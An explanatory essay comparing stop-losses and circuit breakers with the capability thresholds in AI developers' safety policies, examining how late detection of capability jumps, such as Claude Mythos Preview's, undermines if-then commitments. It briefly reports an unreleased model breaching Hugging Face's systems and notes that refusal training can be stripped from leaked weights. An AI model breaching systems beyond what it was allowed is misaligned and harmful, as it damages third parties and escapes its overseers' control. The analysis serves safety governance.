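# How threshold-triggered AI safety commitments fail when capabilities jump

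## Stop-losses, circuit breakers and AI capability thresholds

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for handling severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Most such policies rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has some dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, or delay until it does. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the promise.

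Financial markets have used rules like these for much longer. Investors place stop-losses, exchanges operate circuit breakers, and economists have decades of price data on how both behave in a crash. AI developers have about three years of experience with their version, and OpenAI first placed a model at its highest threshold only in September 2026. Markets therefore provide most of the evidence on how pre-agreed triggers work when the thing they track moves suddenly. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the rules are.

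### How the three rules work

A stop-loss is a rule or order to exit an investment once losses reach a set level. Investors set it in advance because people watching a price fall tend to hold on and hope it recovers. For example, an investor might buy a share at $100 and tell a broker to sell if the price falls to $90. Once a trade takes place at $90 or lower, the broker sells at whatever the next buyer will pay, which is usually close to $90, though nobody guarantees it.

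A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that halts trading once prices move by a set amount. In the United States, the market-wide version tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal session. Halts give traders time to take in the news and buyers time to turn up.

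The standard account of the if-then commitment is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea the year before. In the paper's short example, if an AI model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

All three rules have the same six parts, though the parts look very different once filled in.

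| Part | Stop-loss | Circuit breaker | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Price of one holding | Fall in a share index since the last close | A model's ability at a dangerous task, estimated from tests |
| How often | At every trade | Continuously in trading hours | Before a release, at chosen points in training, or every few months |
| Threshold | $90 | 7%, 13% and 20% | For example, real help to a novice making a biological weapon |
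| Action | Sell | Halt trading | Add safeguards, and delay the model if they are not ready |
| Time the action takes | Usually under a second | Almost none | Weeks at least, and longer for safeguards that nobody has built yet |
| Rule for resuming | None: the investor decides whether to buy back | A fixed clock | The developer judges the safeguards good enough |

The weakest part of an AI capability threshold is its measurement. A share price can be read from the last trade, but testers have to infer a model's capabilities. Karnofsky starts from the experiment that would settle the matter. Testers would give determined people with no expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who lack the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can run a slow and expensive laboratory version with a harmless stand-in for the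 pathogen. They can also put a human expert in the model's place to learn which steps novices get stuck on, then write quick automated questions from the transcripts. Or they can simply ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

That last kind of test is the cheapest and was the most common when Karnofsky wrote. The questions are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them is probably below the threshold, but a model that passes them may or may not be above it. This is called a rule-out evaluation.

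OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a similar procedure. It pairs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If a model reaches such a score, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group can declare the capability threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out the dangerous behaviour) or laboratory studies. The committee weighs all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to get work out of it. A stop-loss, by contrast, is triggered without a committee, by a price that is not later revised.

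Another reason some thresholds are hard to observe is that they describe a rate of change. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it has produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and has kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI rightly labels the second test a lagging indicator, because no one can confirm that it has been met until the developer has already had several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

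Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a comparable threshold, for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. A doubled pace means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic lets itself act on an *expected* doubling as well as an observed one, which helps with the lag. But it reports that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026.

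After a circuit breaker halts trading, the exchange reopens once a set time has passed. The nearest AI example of a pause and restart is OpenAI's handling of its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra and was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and announced that OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. As evidence, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But no one had set beforehand what figure would be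 enough, and OpenAI decided when to resume even though it gained from resuming.

### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

A conditional promise is attractive because it requires little until the condition is met. Karnofsky presents the framework as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. If a model lacks the dangerous capability, its developer can carry on as before, apart from the testing.

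This makes the promise a possible compromise. People who think AI will soon be able to coach a novice through making a weapon can expect the commitment to lead to strong safeguards soon, while people who think this is decades away or will never happen can expect some tests and not much else. Neither side has to persuade the other about timing, which was the subject they were least likely to agree on in 2024 and still is.

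Karnofsky also expected the promises to be useful long before anything triggered them. Test designers would know what to test for. A company could work backwards from when it expected the capability to estimate when it would need safeguards that resist jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions) and security that prevents theft of the model. Anthropic reported this effect, saying its security and red-teaming groups were hiring heavily to be ready in time. Companies trying the idea voluntarily would also find out which versions were practical before a regulator wrote one into law.

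Karnofsky acknowledges that the safeguards may not exist when the condition comes true. Jailbreak resistance was an open problem in 2024, and he saw no guarantee that it would be solved by any particular date. He answers with the delay clause, under which a developer that cannot protect a model with the dangerous capability should not deploy it, or even store it, until it can. He adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model has the capability.

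A company gives up little by making an if-then commitment today, but it must be willing to accept a potentially very large loss later, when it has a valuable new model and competitors close behind. The argument for these commitments therefore depends on the company honoring the delay clause and on the warning signs coming early enough to be useful.

### The assumption under examination

Every rule of this kind assumes that someone will notice the threshold near the moment of crossing, and with time to act.

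A little notation makes the requirement plain. Let *s* be the date on which a developer starts building the safeguards that a threshold calls for. Let *L* be the safeguard lead time, meaning the time needed to build, test and deploy them. And let *h* be the first date on which the new capability could do serious harm, whether through release, theft or use inside the company. The commitment does its job if

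*s* + *L* ≤ *h*.

Suppose that *L* is four months. If capability rises steadily, the developer can extend the trend, see the crossing coming five months ahead, and have its safeguards ready a month early. Now suppose instead that capability jumps, and that the developer finds out from a test two months after the crossing. The same safeguards arrive six months late. The only difference between the two cases is the date *s*. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is general.)

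A developer can still fix the second case by moving *h*. If it tests every model before release and actually holds back the ones that fail, late detection delays the release and costs the developer money, but leaves the public no worse off. This is a strong point in favour of if-then commitments. Investors have no close equivalent, because they cannot postpone a fall in prices. But holding back a release does not prevent theft of the model, or harm that the model causes during training and testing. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

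The policy writers knew that they were relying on steady progress. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not set up some of its tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that it might need numerical predictions in future. Karnofsky opens his paper by warning that AI capabilities could change quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. If he is right, that is a problem for the planning benefits he describes a few pages later.

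### What the policies commit to

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. The conditions vary a good deal in strength. In the table below, the Anthropic and OpenAI rows give each company's latest published version. The other three rows give older versions, with their dates, which may no longer be in force.

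| Policy | Domains | Trigger | Action | Is a stop binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Anthropic's judgement that a model fits the description | Planned safeguards, with a public Risk Report every three to six months | Only for automated research, and only in two competitive situations |
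| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High or Critical capability, as judged by OpenAI | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Yes on paper, at Critical, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | An early-warning test score for a "Critical Capability Level" | Safeguards chosen case by case | Partly: a hold, or extra protocols in its place |
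| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario (critical), or bring one much closer (high) | Critical: stop development. High: no release until safeguards lower the risk | Yes on paper, as judged by Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Test scores, such as answering 1 in 20 or more of the requests it should refuse | Safeguards that bring the score down | For deployment only |

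For each of four thresholds, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table therefore consists mostly of plans and recommendations rather than if-then commitments. The industry column is much more demanding. At the threshold for novel weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get past, while its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and share its findings on the most likely threats with policymakers. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

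The promises to delay are in an appendix, and they cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two cases. In the first, it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The policy contains no promise to stop in the situation between these two, a close race in which some competitors are careless, which most people would consider the most likely. It also contains no such promise for a model that crosses either of the weapons thresholds but not the research one. The original 2023 policy did include a general commitment to pause.

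Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, and it has done so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and fairly listed it under voluntary actions. The pause may well be right, but it is no evidence that capability thresholds work, just as an investor's sale on a hunch is no evidence that a stop-loss works. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still gives version 3.4 as current.

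OpenAI's text is firmer. A model at the High level needs adequate security during development and adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes the specification itself, so the halt can end as soon as it has written one it considers good enough. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

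When Astra arrived, OpenAI began a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new security rules. This response may well have been sensible, but it is milder than what most readers would take "halt further development" to mean.

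The April 2025 version will probably change soon. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced a revision eleven days after finding that it could not rule Critical out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI then released Astra under the existing framework on 3 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, for the related practice of writing structured safety arguments before large training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current methods at length in November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version by early December 2026.

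The first version of Google DeepMind's framework also gave the company an alternative to pausing. If a model reached a warning score before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Karnofsky noted that it also didn't specify which safeguards went with which capability level. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. xAI, by contrast, published specific numbers, which are easier for outsiders to check. But these numbers measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so outsiders can learn little from them about what the model could do without those safeguards.

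### What the law adds

All five policies began as voluntary documents. Legislators have attached duties to the thresholds that companies choose for themselves, but no law yet sets its own capability threshold at which a developer must stop.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk, and to follow that framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. A company that ignores its own threshold may therefore be breaking the law, but it can legally change the threshold first if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

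The European Union's AI Act goes further on substance: it legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk in advance, state which tiers they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within the acceptable tiers. This comes close to an if-then commitment overseen by a regulator. However, the developer still proposes the tiers, and Meta declined to sign.

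Companies have begun to separate their legal compliance documents from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy for managing the most serious risks. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents. So a threshold in a company's own policy may not be enforceable in court.

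### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Prices are observed almost continuously. A busy share trades many times a second, and people remark on gaps between prices. AI developers assess capability far less often. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. It adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI tests before each major deployment, and during development if its forecasts give it reason to. Capability keeps changing between these assessments without anyone measuring it.

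Stop-losses and capability thresholds also guard against different kinds of loss. An investor whose stop-loss fails loses more than planned, but can often earn the money back or wait for the price to recover, so financial researchers can sensibly ask whether stop-losses make money on average over thousands of trades. The harms that frontier safety policies address do not average out this way. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it reserves its tracked categories for harms that would be immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy. A rule that works nine times in ten may be inadequate for preventing such harms, even if it would be good enough for a trader.

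Finally, a released or stolen model cannot be recalled, whereas an exchange can close for the night and even cancel trades that it considers clearly mistaken. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, an advantage that the analogy tends to hide, but only while it keeps control of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, as Karnofsky points out, and can run the model for as long as they have the hardware. If a developer discovers that a model was past a threshold after its weights have been published or stolen, the safeguards it builds next will protect only its later models.

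## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capability

A capability jump is a rise in measured capability between successive observations that is well above the earlier trend. People use "jump" more loosely, for at least four different events, and some cause more trouble for a pre-agreed trigger than others.

| Event | Example | Effect on a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying ability breaks from its trend | A new training method adds months of progress at once | The developer loses that many months of warning, once |
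| A scoring rule turns steady improvement into a steep rise on one test | The test gives no credit for partial success | False alarm if partial success is already harmful, real alarm if harm needs the whole task |
| Progress is smooth, but people measure it rarely | Six months of ordinary progress shows up in one round of tests | The developer loses warning, but could get it back by testing more often |
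| The trend becomes steeper for good | AI starts to speed up AI research | Every later threshold arrives sooner |

Steady growth in capability can look like a series of large steps when models are tested rarely. Anthropic tracks its models on an index of general capability, which rose by about 13.6 points a year up to early 2026. On that trend, monthly tests would show steps of about 1.1 points, and tests every six months would show steps of 6.8 points. Six months is a realistic interval, since under the rules in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card*, full testing was due once effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of smaller improvements had built up.

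A 6.8-point step poses much the same problem when the results come in, whether it came from six months of routine work or from one clever idea, because the developer learns of it all at once and has only the remaining time to respond. Testing more often would split the step into smaller ones only if it came from routine work.

A one-off gain and a lasting change of slope are also hard to tell apart at first. Suppose two thresholds lie 13.6 and 27.2 points above today's best model, which puts them one and two years away at the old pace. After a one-off gain of 5.8 points, they are about 7 and 19 months away. If the slope doubles instead, they are 6 and 12 months away. The time to the nearer threshold is almost the same in both cases, but a developer that mistakes a doubled slope for a one-off gain will be about seven months late in preparing for the farther one.

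### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about jumps by comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers, and scores rose sharply at that size.

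*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only when all five are right. The score is then *p*⁵. As *p* climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, even though the model's accuracy on each digit has improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could have this effect.

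The reply is convincing about many of the early examples, but it is less reassuring about safety than it sounds, because many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, are all-or-nothing.

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser shows both sides of this. Each model receives known crashes from an old version of the browser and tries to build an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software should prevent. A model gets half credit for controlling the processor's registers, an intermediate step, and full credit for an exploit that works. Anthropic published these results in May 2026, with the models' safeguards switched off:

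| Model | At least the intermediate step | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the rate of partial success rises by about a quarter, while the rate of working exploits rises eightfold. The eightfold rise is what matters for harm, since only working exploits do damage. But partial scores are more useful for warning, because they were already climbing fast across the two weaker Opus-class models, when a tester who counted only working exploits would have seen almost none.

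### Predicting when a specific ability will arrive

Researchers have since asked whether developers could predict such rises, with mixed results at best. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on predicting performance at particular tasks from smaller models. Scores followed a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the pattern completely.

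Some apparent jumps may be partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, because some runs learned the skill and others didn't. The chance of success changed gradually with model size, but a single run could still look like a breakthrough. Most of these experiments used small models and simple tasks, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. If they do, a frontier developer would have difficulty seeing the gradual change, because it usually trains a model of a given size only once.

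Overall capability is much easier to extrapolate than specific abilities, if someone can measure it. A developer can therefore be confident that its next model will be better overall without knowing which new dangerous abilities it will have.

### How to build one index from many tests

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only briefly, because early models all score near zero, scores then rise quickly, and later models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produced the paper with co-authors and funding from Google DeepMind.

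Their model gives each AI system a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The expected score is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α controls how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An invented benchmark shows why this helps. Suppose *D* is 2.5, α is 4, and capability starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.55 a year. The yearly scores are 2%, 14%, 60% and 93%. Anyone watching only this benchmark would report a breakthrough in the third year, even though capability rose by the same amount every year. Solving the formula for capability recovers the steady rise.

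A computer estimates *C*, *D* and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, here 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Two systems can be compared without having been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as overlapping results connect them. On the resulting scale, the best available systems improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

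The scale still reduces many skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their general level predicted, and worse on one involving images. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers had just begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The team deliberately chose that date as a hard case.

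Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a change in the pace of progress. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, their method detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. But in simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst settings. On real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. A method like this is useful for prompting a closer look, as they recommend, but it is much too noisy to trigger a disruptive action by itself.

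### The size of the Mythos Preview jump

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, introduced the company's own version of Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores do not match Epoch's.

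To look for a change in the pace of progress, Anthropic plots only its record-setting models against time. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 slope is so steep because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the line after the break is very short and has only one new model on it. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been about half as steep.

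This range runs from below to above the doubled pace that defines Anthropic's automated-research threshold, so an outsider who knew only the slope ratio could argue either way about whether the model had crossed it.

The error bars on the model's score were also quite large, according to Anthropic, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model at this level precisely. A different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the score. To guard against false alarms, Anthropic refit the index as of each earlier release date and checked whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. But it had only a handful of record-setting models to work with.

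A simpler measure, which does not depend on a breakpoint, is how far the model sits above the old trend line. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the announcement, gives the figures. The trend through Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sat about 5.8 points above it. That put Mythos Preview about 0.43 years, or five months, ahead of the trend. This is a substantial jump, about as large as the gain that ordinary progress would produce between two rounds of testing half a year apart.

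### What caused it

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to particular advances, and the people behind those advances said in interviews that AI models had not helped much. Anthropic admitted that this was the hardest reason to support in public because the details are commercially sensitive, though some outside reviewers saw more of them.

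Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects how Anthropic built it, with help from earlier, weaker models. Any speed-up that Mythos Preview brings to research would only show up in its successors. Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought.

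The last reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with the model as without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that a full doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. This calculation relies on an uncertain estimate of how much progress speeds up when researchers produce more. Anthropic held its overall conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

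*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 system card, offers the more mundane explanation that Mythos Preview is a larger model and gained from its size. Both explanations could be true, since human researchers may have worked out how to train a larger model well.

The cause of a jump matters a great deal for the automated-research threshold, but much less for thresholds on weapons or hacking. A model that can help build a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its training method was developed by people or by AI.

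### A larger jump in one kind of hacking

A general index can hide a larger jump in a single area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied the index method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Models from two companies were ahead of the trend, which suggests that progress in this area may have been speeding up more generally, so part of Mythos Preview's seven-month lead may not be specific to Anthropic.

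Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already found. Epoch AI considered the evidence for a big jump in that skill unambiguous. Finding new flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is much weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using the model. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a large increase in spending could have produced a similar increase in reports with older models.

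The clearest comparison comes from curl, a widely used piece of software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four false positives. Curl is an unusually hard case because earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws, but the result fits Epoch AI's view that older models were already good at finding flaws. The newer model's advantage at this task may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

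Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview came from people testing different versions of it. A version saved partway through development performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. So a developer can miss a jump if it tests an early version and assumes the finished model will be similar.

Anthropic's largest measured capability jump of 2026 was in hacking, for which its policy has no capability threshold.

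### Whether the faster pace lasted

The first hint came from Opus 4.7, which was about 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* shows a similarly small rise on the public index, from 156 for Opus 4.6 to 157.

Opus 4.7 landed on the old trend line, which is decent evidence that Anthropic's main product line had not changed pace by April. It doesn't show whether the pace changed afterward, because nine days was far too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7. The slope ratio did not fall when Opus 4.7 came out, because Anthropic's method leaves out models that don't set a record.

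Claude Opus 4.8 was also on trend in May. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend line, at about the level of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture inconclusive. Hacking results improved much more. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 for such tasks, so the kind of ability that had set Mythos Preview apart reached the Opus line through general improvement, about three months later.

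By September Anthropic had a firmer view. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, concluded that Mythos Preview had probably been a one-time event that raised the whole trend line, and that progress had since returned to its earlier pace. The published scores are consistent with this. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 twelve weeks later, a gain of 2.5 points, or about 11 a year. That is close to the earlier 13.6 and far below 67.

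The check is rough, however. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a width equal to more than nine months of progress at the old pace. Refitting the index can also shift a score noticeably. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3 in July, nearly two points higher than in September. With errors this large, a moderately faster pace could easily go unnoticed over three months.

Some evidence, however, suggests that progress may have sped up. Anthropic's August risk report mentioned early signs of potential acceleration, and the company acknowledged in September that its internal indicators lag, which would make a very recent change hard to measure. On the public index, the best model that Epoch AI tracks now scores 173, sixteen points above Opus 4.7. At Anthropic's old pace, a gain of that size would take about fourteen months, but this one took less than eight. The comparison is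 loose, since Opus 4.7 was not the best model when it came out and the two indices use different tests, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

METR's time horizons are another way to measure the pace of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that horizons had doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four months from 2024. That possible speed-up of about 1.75 times is close to the 1.95 times that Ho and colleagues found in their index for the same year. These two fairly different measures both indicate that progress became faster in 2024 and stayed faster at least into 2025.

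Time horizons provide less evidence about Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converted Anthropic's index scores into expected time horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Such conversions are reasonable, since the two measures track each other closely, but they cannot independently confirm the jump because they are calculated from the same index scores.

METR's later assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, relied on other evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and three kinds of task that METR ran itself. The model did strikingly well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend rise in some skills relevant to AI research, but noted that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model was still below expert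 level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. Anthropic's index showed Mythos 5.1 improving at the ordinary pace overall, but such an average can stay on trend even when the specific ability covered by a threshold is well above it.

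## Gaps: crossing a threshold between two measurements

A gap occurs when a quantity crosses a threshold between two observations or trades, so nobody can act at the threshold itself. The overshoot is how far past the threshold the quantity is when someone first sees the crossing. For example, one round of tests may show an AI model comfortably below a capability threshold and the next may show its successor well above it, so no test finds a model at the threshold, where the developer planned to act.

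A developer can allow for this with a buffer, a margin between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. The size of the buffer should depend on how large the overshoot is likely to be. Traders have lost money on this problem, and mathematicians have partly solved it.

### Why a stop order does not guarantee its price

Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares and has placed a stop order at $90. The order does nothing until the price falls to $90, when it becomes a market order, an instruction to sell immediately at the best available price. If the waiting buyers want 200 shares at $89.90, 300 at $89.50 and 500 at $88, the investor sells to all of them and receives an average of $88.83 a share. The order has worked correctly, but there weren't enough buyers at $90 to take all 1,000 shares.

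Suppose instead that the company admits to fraud after the market closes, and the first trade the next morning is at $70. That is the first price at or below $90, so the stop fires and the investor gets about $70. A faster broker could not have done better, because nobody traded at the prices in between.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders warns that the stop price is only a trigger, and that the sale price can be very different when the market moves fast. It also describes the stop-limit order, which sells only at a chosen price or better and so may not sell at all. With a limit of $85, the investor in the example would not sell at $70, but would still own the shares if the price fell to $40.

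A developer that promises to act as soon as it detects that a model has crossed a threshold cannot promise how far past the threshold the model will be by then.

### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro worth at least 1.20 francs by offering to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. In December 2014, the bank's governor was still promising to enforce this limit "with the utmost determination". The bank abandoned it without warning at 9:30 GMT on 15 January 2015.

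Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Judgment Day*, reconstructed what happened next from the records of EBS, the main electronic platform for trading francs. Standing orders to buy more than 450 million euros, most of them presumably the central bank's, disappeared 15 seconds before the announcement. The exchange rate barely moved for the first 44 seconds after it. Then the euro fell below 1.20 francs, and a few times during the next minute or so there were no buyers of euros for several seconds, so market orders to sell could not be filled.

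The franc rose by as much as 41% against the euro that day, according to Swissinfo. Equivalently, the euro fell about 29% against the franc, briefly to around 0.85 francs.

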